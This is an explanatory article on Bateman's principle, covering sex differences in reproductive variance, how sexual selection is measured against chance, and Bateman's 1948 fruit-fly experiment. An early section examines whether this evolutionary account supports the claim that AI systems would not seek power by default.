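# Bateman's principle: the evidence on male reproductive variance and its bearing on dominance and AI power-seeking

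## Bateman's principle and the argument about power-seeking that uses it

Bateman's principle is the claim that males vary more than females in how many offspring they leave, because an extra mate adds more to a male's total than to a female's. It is named after Angus John Bateman, an English geneticist who published an experiment on fruit flies in 1948. Since the 1970s, biologists have used it to explain why males of many species fight over females and display to them, and social scientists have used it to support claims about men and women. It can also be the first step in an argument that artificial intelligence would not share the human appetite for power, because that appetite is a product of male competition.

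Two imaginary villages illustrate the claim. Each has ten men and ten women, and every woman has three children. In the first village everybody marries once, so every man also has three children. In the second, one man has four wives, another has three, another two and another one, and six men never marry. The husbands have twelve, nine, six and three children, and the bachelors have none. Men must average three children in both villages, since every child has one father and one mother. But the variance in men's number of children (the average squared distance from the mean) is zero in the first village and 18 in the second. Among women it is zero in both.

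In *Bateman's principles and human sex roles*, Brown, Laland and Borgerhoff Mulder (2009) gathered figures for 18 human populations. They found that the ratio of male to female variance in reproductive success ranged from 0.79, where women's success varied slightly more than men's, to 4.75 among the Dogon of Mali.

### The terms

Reproductive success is the number of offspring an individual has over a season or a lifetime, depending on the study. Reproductive variance is how much that number varies among individuals of one sex in a population. Mating success is the number of mates an individual has. Researchers measure it either by watching animals mate or by inferring the mates from the parentage of the offspring. The two methods can disagree because matings that produce no offspring can't be inferred from parentage.

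Sexual selection is selection that arises from differences among individuals of one sex in gaining mates or fertilisations. Heavier antlers can spread even if they don't help stags survive the winter, as long as stags with heavier antlers mate with more hinds. Brown and colleagues point out that unequal outcomes lead to sexual selection only if success depends on some trait of the individual. If the six bachelors of the second village were unmarried purely by chance, their lack of wives would not favour any trait.

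Anisogamy is the difference in size and number between eggs and sperm. Biologists use it to define the sexes, calling an animal female if it makes the larger and less numerous sex cells, regardless of its appearance or which parent cares for the young.

### From Darwin to a set of measurements

Charles Darwin set out the theory of sexual selection at length in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He described two processes, competition within one sex for mates and choice by one sex among members of the other, and observed that males usually competed and females usually chose. His explanation was weak. According to Brown and colleagues, he attributed males' eagerness to small sperm being easier to transport than large eggs. The theory was received coolly, and the sceptics included Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin. *Sexual Selection and the Treatment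 of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* says the next hundred years produced little theory, apart from the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher, and scarcely more fieldwork.

Bateman bred small groups of fruit flies with visible inherited markers and used the offspring to work out which adults had mated with each other. He concluded that reproductive success varied more among males than among females, and that a male's offspring increased with his number of mates while a female's hardly did. He argued that this was because eggs take more resources to make than sperm, so a female's output depends on how many eggs she can make and a male's on how many he can fertilise. In a passage quoted in Lehtonen's *Bateman gradients from first principles* (2022), Bateman wrote that the "primary cause" of selection among males is that females produce far fewer sex cells. For mammals, according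 to Wade and Shuster, he named nourishing young in the womb and producing milk as the corresponding limits.

Bateman expected his conclusion to hold beyond flies, for nearly all sexually reproducing organisms except a few primitive ones and strictly monogamous species with equal numbers of each sex. He also argued that selection should favour "an undiscriminating eagerness in the males and a discriminating passivity in the females". He applied the same reasoning to humans and expected men to compete with each other more than women do.

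Few people took this up for over twenty years. Snyder and Gowaty (2007), in *A Reappraisal of Bateman's Classic Study of Intrasexual Selection*, report 15 citations of the paper before the emergence of sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution, and nearly a thousand after it. By the late 2010s the total had reached 3,508, according to Borgerhoff Mulder (2024), in *Bateman's Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography*. Two biologists brought the paper to wider attention. Geoffrey Parker used Bateman's conclusions in his 1970 theory of sperm competition, the contest between the sperm of different males to fertilise the same eggs. Robert Trivers used them in a 1972 chapter for a volume marking the centenary of Darwin's book, and Trivers's version carried the idea into the study of human behaviour.

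Trivers (1972), in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, thanked the zoologist Ernst Mayr for "the key reference", presumably Bateman's paper. He reported from it that 21 per cent of the males had left no surviving offspring, against 4 per cent of the females. He then replaced investment in sex cells with a broader measure, parental investment, which he defined as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving and lowers the parent's ability to invest in others. He argued that whichever sex invests more per offspring becomes a scarce resource, and members of the other sex compete for it.

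Trivers measured parental investment by how much it reduces the parent's ability to invest in other offspring. A bird that defends its brood against a predator therefore invests heavily even if it uses little energy, because it may die. Effort to win a mate does not count. This made the theory testable in a way that a rule about sperm and eggs was not. If males compete because they invest less, females should compete in species where males invest more. Trivers pointed to phalaropes, shorebirds in which only the males brood the eggs and care for the chicks. The females tend to be larger, brighter and more aggressive, and they court the males and fight over them. Where both parents invest about equally, he expected reproductive success to vary similarly in both sexes.

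The next large change came from Stevan Arnold, an evolutionary biologist who in 1994 separated out three claims in Bateman's results, building on work that he and Michael Wade had published in 1980. Brown and colleagues and Janicke, Häderer and colleagues (2016), in *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom*, list them in this order:

1. Males vary more than females in reproductive success.
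2. Males vary more than females in mating success.
3. Reproductive success depends more strongly on mating success in males than in females.

The second village fits all three principles. Its men differ in how many children and wives they have, and each additional wife brings a man three more children. If pregnancy and nursing limit how many children a woman can have, a woman who took a second husband would still have three. The third principle concerns a slope, the number of offspring gained per extra mate, which biologists now call the Bateman gradient. Brown and colleagues treat it as the key to the other two principles, because one cannot tell from a difference in variance alone which sex is under stronger selection. Some authors, such as Snyder and Gowaty, list variance in mates first.

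Arnold's separation turned a general idea about the sexes into quantities that researchers can estimate for males and females of any species. It also made disagreements easier to locate, because a population can satisfy one principle and violate another. The older, looser idea survived, and in *The Darwin-Bateman Paradigm in Historical Context* (2005) the psychologist Donald Dewsbury coined the name "Darwin-Bateman Paradigm" for it. He included males' greater reproductive variance, their greater gain from repeated mating, and the idea that males are eager and indiscriminate while females are choosy. The last of these is about dispositions, which offspring counts do not directly measure. In 2016, Janicke and colleagues wrote that the concept was at the core of sexual selection theory and remained highly controversial.

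### From fruit flies to the wish for power

Bateman's principles, mostly through Trivers, were central to the founding of human sociobiology in the 1970s and of evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits as adaptations. Borgerhoff Mulder, an anthropologist who has worked in this tradition, recalls that researchers began with the fact that men varied more than women in how many children they had, and then asked which men had the most. They found that these men were often successful in other ways, such as being exceptionally skilled hunters. The anthropologist William Irons suggested in 1979 that reproduction might shape what a culture regards as success.

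If a few men in each generation fathered many children while others fathered none, and the men with many children tended to be those who had pushed their way to the top, then a dominance drive could have spread. A dominance drive is a motive to rank above others and control them. It differs from rank itself, since a man may inherit a chieftaincy he never wanted or want one all his life and never get it.

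The connection with AI comes through a worry and a reply to it. Some researchers expect that highly capable AI systems would seek power whatever goals they had, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal; this claim goes by the name of instrumental convergence. The reply is that the worry projects a human trait onto machines. People want power because evolution made them want it, and an intelligent system without that past would lack the wish unless somebody put it there. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have both defended versions of this reply. When it rests on Bateman's principle, the argument has five premises:

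1. Males vary more than females in reproductive success.
2. Sexual selection causes the difference.
3. In humans, this selection favoured men who sought dominance.
4. The human desire for power therefore comes from evolution and not from intelligence.
5. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, so nobody should expect them to seek power by default, that is, without a designer's having intended it.

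Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and they answer to different kinds of evidence.

Testing premise 1 requires offspring counts for both sexes in many species, with reliable paternity data, which are much harder to get than maternity data. Bateman's experiment covered one species of fly in laboratory bottles, so even a sound result would not establish the pattern in other animals, and a flawed one would not rule it out. Whether the experiment was sound and whether the pattern exists are therefore separate questions, although people who cite the 1948 paper for the pattern often treat them as one.

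If males do vary more in reproductive success, the cause might be sexual selection or luck. Brown and colleagues note that matings that happen at random can produce a sex difference in variance if one sex takes longer to become available again after mating. Testing premise 2 therefore means calculating how much variance chance alone would produce (a null model) and comparing it with the observed variance. It also means measuring Bateman gradients and finding out whether the successful individuals share a trait.

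Premise 3 concerns only humans, and it is about a motive rather than numbers of offspring. The relevant evidence comes from genealogies, parish records and fieldwork in small human societies, along with anything that can show that the desire for rank is heritable. Even if sexual selection among men was strong, it could have favoured other traits. Skill at hunting, or the ability to keep a wife and raise her children, might have increased a man's number of descendants as much as a desire to control his neighbours.

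According to premise 4, the desire for power comes from evolution and not from intelligence. Counting offspring cannot settle this, because the desire could come from both. Someone who doesn't care about rank could still want money and allies after noticing that most plans go better with them. Psychological evidence on whether people want power for its own sake or for what it gets them is relevant to the premise, and so is analysis of what any agent with goals has reason to do. Premise 4 also moves from men to human beings in general, so evidence about women's ambitions matters too.

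The evidence on premise 5 comes from how developers train AI systems and how those systems behave in tests and in use. The premise could be false even if the evolutionary account of men were entirely right, because training on human writing, or on long tasks where controlling resources helps, might produce similar behaviour in a different way. It could also be true even if the first three premises were false, since AI systems have no ancestors that competed for mates.

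## How sexual selection is measured, and what chance alone produces

Researchers mostly test premises 1 and 2 with four measures, which can be calculated by hand for a small group, such as six males and six females in one breeding season.

| Male | Mates | Offspring | Female | Mates | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | P | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | Q | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | R | 1 | 5 |
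| D | 1 | 5 | S | 1 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 7 | T | 2 | 5 |
| F | 4 | 15 | U | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 30 | Total | 8 | 30 |

F fathered all the offspring of P and S. Q bred with D, and R with E. T had three offspring by C and two by F, while U had two by E and four by F.

As in the two villages, males and females must have the same total number of mates and of offspring. There are as many males as females here, so the averages are also the same, at 1.33 mates and five offspring.

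### The four measures

The opportunity for selection, I, is the variance in reproductive success divided by the square of its mean:

I = variance of offspring number ÷ (mean offspring number)²

The males' distances from their mean of five are −5, −5, −2, 0, 2 and 10. The squares add up to 158. Dividing by six gives a variance of 26.3, and dividing that by 25, the squared mean, gives an I of 1.05. The females' variance is 0.33, and their I is 0.013. Dividing by the squared mean puts every population on one scale, so a bird with five chicks can be compared with a fish that has five thousand fry. Dividing each individual's total by the mean first and then taking the variance gives the same I.

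The opportunity for sexual selection, I_s, is the same calculation for mates:

I_s = variance of mate number ÷ (mean mate number)²

It comes to 1.06 for the males and 0.125 for the females.

I and I_s set upper limits on the strength of selection. If body size completely determined how many offspring each male had, the average father, counted once for each of his children, would be larger than the average male by the square root of I, or 1.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the mean.) Biologists call this gap the selection differential. No trait can have a larger one, and a trait that only partly determines offspring number will have a smaller one. For the females in the example, the limit is 0.12 standard deviations.

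The Bateman gradient, usually written β, is the slope of the straight line that best fits offspring number against mate number:

β = covariance of mates and offspring ÷ variance of mates

In the example, each additional mate is associated with 3.7 more offspring for a male and 0.75 more for a female. The gradients in relative values are 0.99 for males and 0.20 for females. A male with twice the average number of mates would therefore be expected to have about twice the average number of offspring, while a female with twice the average number of mates would be expected to have only a fifth more than average.

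Janicke and colleagues treat I and I_s as upper limits and the gradient as an estimate of the average strength and direction of selection. Because the gradient is an average, it can hide a difference between the effect of a first mate and that of later mates. If a seventh female finds no mate and has no offspring, the female gradient rises from 0.20 to 0.63, although a second mate adds exactly as many offspring as before. The increase reflects only the fact that a female needs one mate to breed. For this reason, Fromonteil, Marie-Orleach and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry*, suggest calculating the gradient both with and without individuals that never mated.

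The fourth measure multiplies the gradient by the square root of I_s:

Jones's index = β × √I_s

Jones (2009), in *On the Opportunity for Sexual Selection, the Bateman Gradient*, proposed this index as an upper limit on the selection differential of any trait that works by gaining mates. The index is zero if all males have the same number of mates, however steep the gradient, or if extra mates bring no extra offspring. It is 1.02 for the males in the example and 0.07 for the females. Fromonteil and colleagues report that in a simulation study it tracked sexual selection better than either I_s or the gradient alone. Actual selection in a population can still be far weaker than this limit.

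All four measures depend on counting every individual. Suppose a researcher recorded only males who held a territory, and so missed A and B. I_s for the males would drop from 1.06 to 0.38, because the two zeros contributed much of the original value. The researcher could detect the mistake from the totals. The remaining four males would average 7.5 offspring against the females' five, which is possible only if males are scarcer than females or some males were not counted.

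### Matings handed out at random

If 1,000 matings are distributed at random among 1,000 males, with every male equally likely to get each one, about 37 per cent of the males will get none, 37 per cent one, 18 per cent two and 8 per cent three or more. The mean is one and the variance is about one, so I_s is about one. Anyone who read I_s as the strength of sexual selection would conclude that selection was substantial here, although the males differ only in luck.

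In a lottery like this, the variance in number of mates roughly equals the mean, so I_s is roughly one divided by the average number of mates. It is about 0.5 when males average two mates and about 2 when they average half a mate. I_s therefore rises as mates become scarcer, regardless of the males' traits.

The same test can be applied to the six males by keeping each female's number of mates from the table but drawing those mates at random. Male I_s then averages 0.56, and it reaches the observed 1.06 or more in about one such season in eight. Male I averages 0.66, while the female figure stays at 0.013. More than half of the gap between the sexes in I would therefore exist even if the males were interchangeable, because a female has about five offspring whichever male she draws, while a male gets whole broods or none.

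| | Males, as observed | Females, as observed | Males, mates drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.05 | 0.013 | 0.66 |
| I_s | 1.06 | 0.125 | 0.56 |
| Bateman gradient (relative) | 0.99 | 0.20 | about 1 |
| Jones's index | 1.02 | 0.07 | about 0.8 |

The male gradient hardly changes in the lottery, because each mate still brings a male a brood. A steep male gradient is therefore evidence of how many offspring a male gains per mate, but not evidence that males with some particular quality get more mates, as premise 2 requires.

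The ecologist William Sutherland argued in the 1980s that chance could produce a sex difference in variance, even the one in Bateman's flies. Stephen Hubbell and Leslie Johnson built on this in 1987, showing that differences in lifetime mating success come from both luck and selection. They argued that selection should be measured using only the variance that luck doesn't explain, which requires a null model such as the lottery above.

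Many researchers went on using I_s without one. Klug, Heuschele and colleagues, in *The mismeasurement of sexual selection*, reviewed 59 studies from 2004 to 2008 that used one of six standard measures of sexual selection. I_s accounted for about 39 per cent of the measurements and Bateman gradients for about 15 per cent. Biologists who recommend I_s regularly acknowledge that it is only an upper limit on the strength of sexual selection, but Klug and colleagues quoted several who nonetheless used "opportunity" and "strength" interchangeably. The values I_s can take depend on how many males and females there are. If four males compete for two females and each female mates once, I_s can't be lower than 1, which is its value when two males get one mate each. With three males and three females, I_s can be anywhere from zero, if each male gets one mate, to 2, if one male gets all three.

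Klug and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 animals at five sex ratios, from 10 males and 90 females to 90 males and 10 females. When females mated at random, I_s rose with the proportion of males, even though there was no selection. When a male's chance of mating was proportional to the value of a trait, I_s again rose with the proportion of males, but selection on the trait was equally weak at every sex ratio. I_s and selection did rise together when each female took the best of all the males, or the best of half of them. When each female took the best of ten males, which Klug and colleagues thought was perhaps the most realistic case, I_s and selection no longer rose together. I_s was a good guide to selection only where a few males with the favoured trait could monopolise females at every sex ratio.

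Jennions, Kokko and Klug (2012), in *The opportunity to be misled in studies of sexual selection*, then worked through a case with strong selection and large numbers, which should be ideal for I_s. One male in ten has a better sense of smell and is twice as likely as the others to find any given female. Each female mates once. They compared two populations, one with 500 males and 1,000 females and the other with these numbers reversed. In both, the males with the better sense of smell get about 18 per cent of the matings, so selection for the trait is equally strong.

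If males could have fractions of a mate, each would get exactly his expected share, and I_s would be 0.074 in both populations. But males have whole numbers of mates, so some keen-nosed males get none. In 10,000 simulated breeding seasons for each population, I_s averaged 0.57 where females were more numerous and 2.07 where males were. The lottery rule accounts for these figures almost exactly. Luck adds about 0.5 to the 0.074 from selection in the first population, where males average two mates, and about 2 in the second, where they average half a mate.

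Larger samples don't remove the problem, because the effect of chance depends on the number of females per male, not on the number of animals in the study. *More than just noise* (Klug and Stone, 2021) gives a small example. Five males compete for five females, but only two of the males have the trait that females require, and those two are equally attractive. An even split would give them 2.5 mates each, but mates come in whole numbers, so the closest possible split is three and two. This raises I_s from 1.5 to 1.6, although selection on the trait is unchanged.

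Jennions and colleagues were especially worried about comparisons between the sexes. If males compete for scarce mates, the average male has few mates, and chance alone will give males a high I_s. A researcher who expects stronger sexual selection in males, and tests for it by comparing I_s between the sexes, will therefore tend to find it.

Krakauer et al. (2011) defended I_s and the Bateman gradient, agreeing with several of the criticisms but disagreeing strongly with the conclusion. They argued that a researcher who measures selection on particular traits may miss the trait that matters, while I_s reflects the potential for selection on all traits, including unmeasured ones. Jennions and colleagues replied that knowing selection is not acting on certain traits is more informative than knowing it might or might not be acting on unknown ones. The reply is persuasive when I_s is the only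 evidence. Neither side disputes that I_s is only an upper limit on selection, and Jennions and colleagues accept that variance can be used to estimate selection once a null model has shown how much variance to expect from chance.

### Comparing real animals with the lottery

Carleial, Pizzari and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling the causes of temporal variation in the opportunity for sexual selection*, did this for seven species, using day-by-day mating records that earlier researchers had published. The species were a cricket, a water strider, a poison-dart frog, two monkeys, the jackdaw and the red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. For each species, they ran 10,000 simulations of random mating and compared the results with the recorded matings.

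As matings accumulated over several days, I_s fell in both sexes of every species except the jackdaw, which is socially monogamous. The simulated animals showed the same decline, so most of it came from the lottery rule, under which I_s falls as the average number of mates rises. I_s measured one day at a time was far too high. A short field study may therefore report more opportunity for sexual selection than a long one on the same animals.

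Male squirrel monkeys varied more in mating success than random mating would produce, but females did not. The same was true of the poison-dart frogs towards the end of the observations. In the junglefowl, male I was above the random range from the eighth day onwards, while female I stayed within it. These comparisons support premise 2 better than a raw difference in variance does, because they show that males were more unequal than chance alone would make them. But they don't show which trait is responsible, if any. Klug and Stone stress the importance of chance, but they also hold that chance alone cannot cause consistent sex roles.

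A more direct approach is to measure how a particular trait or gene fares under different levels of competition. Sharda, Hollis and Kawecki (2023), in *Sex ratio affects sexual selection against mutant alleles in a locus-specific way*, did this with fruit flies. They let males with a harmful mutation compete with normal males in cages with one male for every two females, equal numbers of each, or two males for every female. One mutation, *ebony*, darkens the body and impairs vision and courtship. When females were more numerous, *ebony* males fathered about as many offspring each as normal males did, but they fell behind as the proportion of males rose. The other mutation was an inserted gene that makes the flies glow green. In the two less crowded settings, selection against it was strongest when the sexes were equal in number, so more rivals per female did not reliably mean stronger selection.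 *A male-biased sex ratio increases the opportunity for precopulatory sexual selection* (2025) also found, in fruit flies, that the Bateman gradient did not change with the sex ratio.

### Deaths among the young: the pronghorn

Chance also affects reproductive success after mating. John Byers, Stacey Dunn and their colleagues studied pronghorn, a hoofed mammal of the North American plains, on the National Bison Range in Montana. In an interview with *The Molecular Ecologist*, excerpted on the blog Denim and Tweed, Dunn said they caught, weighed, measured and tagged nearly all the fawns each spring. Pronghorn are a good candidate for sexual selection. Byers and Waits reported in *Good genes sexual selection in nature* (2006) that each female uses a lot of energy searching for a vigorous male on her own, yet the females' choices converge on a small proportion of the males.

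In 2012 Byers and Dunn published ten years of data in *Science* and claimed that predation on fawns reduced the potential for sexual selection. A male who mates with eight females gains little if predators eat nearly all the fawns.

Whether the potential falls depends on the measure. If each offspring of the six males above has an even chance of dying, regardless of its parents, the slope in raw numbers halves, from 3.7 surviving offspring per mate to about 1.9. But the average male also has half as many survivors, so the relative gradient stays at about 0.99. I rises because the deaths add random variation. In a large population with the same proportions, it rises by about 0.2 in both sexes if half the offspring survive, and by about 1.8 if only a tenth do, which would bring male I to about 2.9 and female I to about 1.8. A 2013 comment in *Science* objected that random deaths leave selection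 on relative success unchanged and increase the opportunity for selection.

Those objections hold for random deaths. But heavy random losses do shrink the contrast between the sexes. Male I is about 80 times female I before any deaths, but only 1.6 times when a tenth survive. Similar variances in the two sexes therefore don't show that mating success was similar too.

Researchers who infer mates from the offspring they sample can also undercount mates. If a male's only fawn by a certain female dies before anyone samples it, the record omits both the fawn and the mate. In *The measure and significance of Bateman's principles*, Collet, Dean and colleagues (2014) cite the pronghorn study as an example of offspring survival affecting the count of mates, and warn that this can bias the gradient.

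### What a slope can't show about cause

In the example, the two females with two mates had five and six offspring, and the four with one mate averaged 4.75, so the slope is positive. A second mate may have increased the number of offspring, for instance if males bring food or if one male's sperm runs short. Alternatively, U may have been the most fertile female from the start, and males may have pursued her for that reason. Her fertility would then explain her number of mates.

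A third possibility is that the way researchers count mates produces the correlation. If they identify mates by testing the offspring, a female with six young has more chances than a female with four to reveal a second father. A trait such as body size could also increase both the number of mates and the number of offspring. Fromonteil and colleagues note that the great majority of published gradients come from correlations, which can't separate these explanations, and that the problem is serious for females because males of many species prefer fertile partners.

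Male gradients have a similar weakness. A male's offspring depend on how many females he mates with, how many eggs they lay and what share of those eggs he fertilises. If males with many mates also fertilise a larger share of each clutch, the slope of a simple line fitted to offspring against mates includes both effects. Sanghvi, Henshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing confounded Bateman gradients*, simulated nine plausible situations in which another factor distorts the male gradient in this way.

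### The junglefowl experiment

Collet and colleagues measured how much these errors matter. At a University of Oxford field station, they kept 13 groups of three cocks and four hens in outdoor pens, about the size and sex ratio of natural groups. They watched each group for ten days and recorded which birds mated. They collected the eggs, incubated them for a week and used genetic markers to identify both parents of all 254 embryos. They then counted each bird's mates in two ways. The usual method counts only partners with whom the bird produced an embryo. The second method also counts partners with whom the bird was seen to mate successfully but produced no embryo.

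The counts differed a good deal. Of the pairs that observers saw mating, 29.4 per cent produced no embryo together. Observers also missed some matings, but only 7.3 per cent of all mates were identified from embryos alone.

| How mates were counted | Male gradient | Female gradient | Male I_s | Female I_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From parentage only | 4.23 | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Parentage and observed matings | 2.82 | 1.50 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
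| The same, allowing for hens' egg numbers and the cock's share of them | 1.67 | | 0.22 | |

The gradients in the table are in embryos per extra mate. With parentage alone, the male slope exceeded the female slope by 2.36. Adding observed matings reduced that gap to 1.32 but hardly changed the sex difference in I_s. The female I_s was then 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero.

Missing matings can steepen or flatten the gradient. If male E in the example had also mated with two more females and fathered nothing by them, the relative gradient would fall from 0.99 to 0.88. If A and B had each mated once without success, it would rise to 1.45, because males with one mate would then average fewer offspring relative to F. In the junglefowl, the net effect of using parentage alone was to overestimate the male slope by 50 per cent and the female slope by 25 per cent.

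Collet and colleagues then jointly estimated the effects of a cock's number of mates, the fertility of those mates and his share of paternity. The slope for number of mates fell to 1.67, so the usual method had overestimated it by 153 per cent. The three components explained 96 per cent of the variation in male reproductive success, whereas the number of mates inferred from parentage explained 57 per cent. Paternity share mattered most, and the fertility of a cock's mates accounted for almost none of the variation.

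Whether the advantage of having many mates was mostly an illusion depends on the question. For how much an extra hen adds to a cock's reproductive success with everything else held constant, 1.67 is the better figure. For how much a trait adds to it, the share of paternity may belong in the total. Collet and colleagues think that socially dominant cocks both reached more hens and mated with each hen more often, which improved their chances of fertilising her eggs. Selection for whatever makes a cock dominant would then work through both routes, and a Bateman gradient that leaves out paternity share would miss the second.

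Collet and colleagues also tested whether the positive female slope was causal. If extra mates made hens lay more, hens with several partners should have laid faster as their partners accumulated. Instead, hens that ended up with more mates were more likely to lay a fertile egg throughout, with no change over time. They then gave 13 hens two treatments each, in random order: three matings with the same cock, and one mating with each of three cocks. They counted each hen's eggs for the next seven days. Having three partners made no detectable difference to the number of eggs (p = 0.69).

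Collet and colleagues calculated that, with only thirteen hens, the test had about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between one-mate and two-mate hens in the pens, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also could not have detected benefits that appear after the eggs are counted, such as healthier chicks. Still, the result and the timing of the eggs together make male preference for fertile hens the better explanation of the female gradient. The usual method would have suggested that hens did best with about two mates, almost exactly the number they had, and a biologist could easily have taken this for a sign that hens were choosing the best mating rate for themselves.

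After all the corrections, cocks still varied more than hens in number of mates and offspring, and extra mates still added more to a cock's number of offspring than to a hen's. Collet and colleagues concluded that Bateman's principles were real in this population and that the usual methods had exaggerated them. But among the nine cocks that took part in more than one group, a cock's success relative to his rivals in one group poorly predicted his success in the next within the same season. Collet and colleagues inferred that reproductive success depended largely on what happened within each group, and much less on fixed qualities of the individual bird.

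## Bateman's 1948 fruit-fly experiment

Bateman was in his late twenties and worked at the John Innes Horticultural Institution in Surrey. He had written his doctoral thesis on crossing between varieties of crop plants. In the fruit-fly experiment, he kept flies together in a bottle for three or four days and worked out parentage from their offspring. Unlike the Oxford junglefowl researchers, he had no observed matings to check the parentage against.

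### The question

Bateman wanted to explain better than Darwin had why competition for mates is mostly among males, and he needed a way to measure that competition. According to Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty (2020), in *Bateman's Data*, he was inspired by Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, under which natural selection raises fitness faster when there is more genetic variation in fitness. If members of one sex compete for mates, some will have many offspring and others few or none. Bateman therefore treated variance in offspring number within a sex as a sign of how strongly selection was acting on that sex. He predicted all three of the sex differences that Arnold later listed as separate principles.

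### Flies, markers and bottles

Bateman used virgin flies, so no female brought in sperm from an earlier mating. Each bottle held five males and five females, or three of each. The paper covers 64 bottles, which held 220 flies of each sex in total.

Each fly carried a mutation that no other fly in its bottle had. The mutations were dominant, so one copy was enough to change the fly's appearance. Bateman used ten of these markers, including Curly, which bends the wings upwards, Plum, which turns the eyes brown, Stubble, which shortens and thickens the bristles, and Microcephalous, which shrinks the eyes or removes them. Every fly had one copy of its marker and one normal copy of the gene, so about half its offspring should inherit the marker. He could hardly have used flies with two copies, because for seven of the ten markers two copies kill the fly.

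Bateman knew that a marker might change how a fly mated. He noted that in a related species, curled wings could make it harder for a female to put her wings between her abdomen and an approaching male. A marker that weakened flies could also distort the comparison between the sexes if only males carried it.

Bateman organised the bottles into six series and changed the conditions as he went along. In series 1, flies aged one, three and six days shared a bottle, while in series 2 all the flies in a bottle were the same age. In series 3 he cut the number of flies of each sex from five to three, apparently because some of the mutants were hard to tell apart, according to Snyder and Gowaty's reconstruction. The nine bottles of that series paired each age of female with each age of male.

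From series 4 on, Bateman ran every cross both ways, giving one set of three markers to the females in some bottles and to the males in others. He first bred the marked flies to a highly inbred strain to remove genetic differences other than the markers. He did this for three generations before series 4, six before series 5 and 15 before series 6. For the last two series, he then crossed the flies to a second inbred strain to restore some variation within each fly's pairs of genes. In series 5 he moved the flies to a fresh bottle every day, probably to see how females used stored sperm.

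Neither the paper nor the surviving laboratory notes contain any observations of the flies' behaviour.

### Reading the parents from the offspring

Bateman's Table 4 shows the results of one bottle as an example. The three females carried the markers Curly, Curly-Lobe (curled wings with small, nicked eyes) and Microcephalous, and the males carried Plum, Hairless and Stubble. The bottle produced 459 adult offspring, which Bateman sorted by their markers.

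| Markers on the offspring | Number | Parents Bateman could identify |
|---|---|---|
| One from each parent | 86 | Both |
| The mother's only | 138 | Mother |
| The father's only | 125 | Father |
| None | 110 | Neither |

A fly with curled wings and brown eyes must be the offspring of the Curly female and the Plum male, so those two mated. A fly whose only marker is curled wings came from the Curly female, but any of the three males could be its father. An unmarked fly could have come from any of the nine possible pairs.

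Only the first group, the double-mutant offspring, showed who had mated with whom. Bateman entered them in a grid, with a column for each female and a row for each male. He counted a pair as having mated if their square contained at least one double mutant. A female's number of mates was the number of filled squares in her column, and a male's was the number in his row.

He measured each fly's reproductive success by counting all the offspring that carried its marker, with or without a second marker. The three females in this bottle had 224 identified offspring and the three males had 211, out of a true total of 459 for each sex. Each fly's score therefore counted about half its offspring, and the two sexes' totals could differ slightly because offspring inherited the markers by chance.

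Bateman's method assumed, in his words, "the complete viability of all the markers". If marked flies survive as well as unmarked ones, each of the four groups should contain a quarter of the offspring. But he counted only adult flies, so his tables left out any that died earlier. His own list of markers recorded reduced survival for some flies with a single copy of a marker. The example bottle had 86 double mutants, fewer than the 115 that would make up a quarter of the offspring, and later critics found too few double mutants in many of his other bottles.

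Even if every offspring survived, the method could miss a mating, because each offspring had only a one-in-four chance of carrying both markers. The chance that none did was about 6 per cent for a pair with ten offspring and 24 per cent for a pair with five. A male could therefore have offspring in Bateman's records but no mate.

### What he found

Trivers later cited 21 per cent of the males (about 46 of 220) and 4 per cent of the females (about nine of 220) as childless. These flies had no offspring that Bateman could identify.

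Bateman reported variances separately for nine groups of bottles, because series 4, 5 and 6 each had two halves with the markers swapped between the sexes. This table counts only offspring that carried the parent fly's marker.

| Series | Bottles | Offspring: female variance | Offspring: male variance | Male ÷ female | Mates: female variance | Mates: male variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 474.9 | 1,377.8 | 2.9 | 0.36 | 1.51 |
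| 2 | 9 | 183.9 | 734.6 | 4.0 | 0.44 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 9 | 858.5 | 2,433.0 | 2.8 | 0.55 | 1.17 |
| 4, first half | 8 | 215.0 | 463.7 | 2.2 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 4, second half | 9 | 454.5 | 1,367.7 | 3.0 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| 5, first half | 4 | 984.6 | 1,604.4 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 5, second half | 4 | 208.9 | 1,700.4 | 8.1 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| 6, first half | 8 | 992.7 | 2,798.4 | 2.8 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 6, second half | 8 | 276.7 | 1,098.0 | 4.0 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

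Variance in offspring number was higher for males than for females in all nine groups, by a factor of 1.6 to 8.1. In series 1, the standard deviation was about 37 offspring for males and 22 for females. Bateman reported that eight of the nine differences were statistically significant, but later critics disputed that count. Variance in number of mates was also higher for males in every group, by a factor of 1.4 to 4.2, though Bateman did not test those differences for significance. Snyder and Gowaty found a few arithmetic errors in the mate figures, but correcting them does not change which sex varied more.

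The laboratory notes that Hoquet and colleagues transcribed show large differences between bottles that the group totals hide. In one series 3 bottle, a single male mated with all three females. He had 166 identified offspring and his two rivals had none, so the male variance was almost 60 times the female variance. In a series 4 bottle, every fly had exactly one mate, as in the first of the two imaginary villages, and the variances were fairly close, at 567 for males and 430 for females. In other bottles, the females varied more than the males. In one from series 5, each fly had two mates, and the females' offspring numbers varied about nine times as much as the males'.

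With only three flies of each sex in a bottle, one male's success or failure can decide the bottle's result. The difference between the sexes was therefore a tendency that Bateman could see only by pooling the figures from many bottles.

He also checked whether the markers, the flies' ages or differences between bottles could account for the variation. He attributed much more variance to age in females (424.6) than in males (20.5), and put the probability that this was random at 5 per cent.

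### Two graphs

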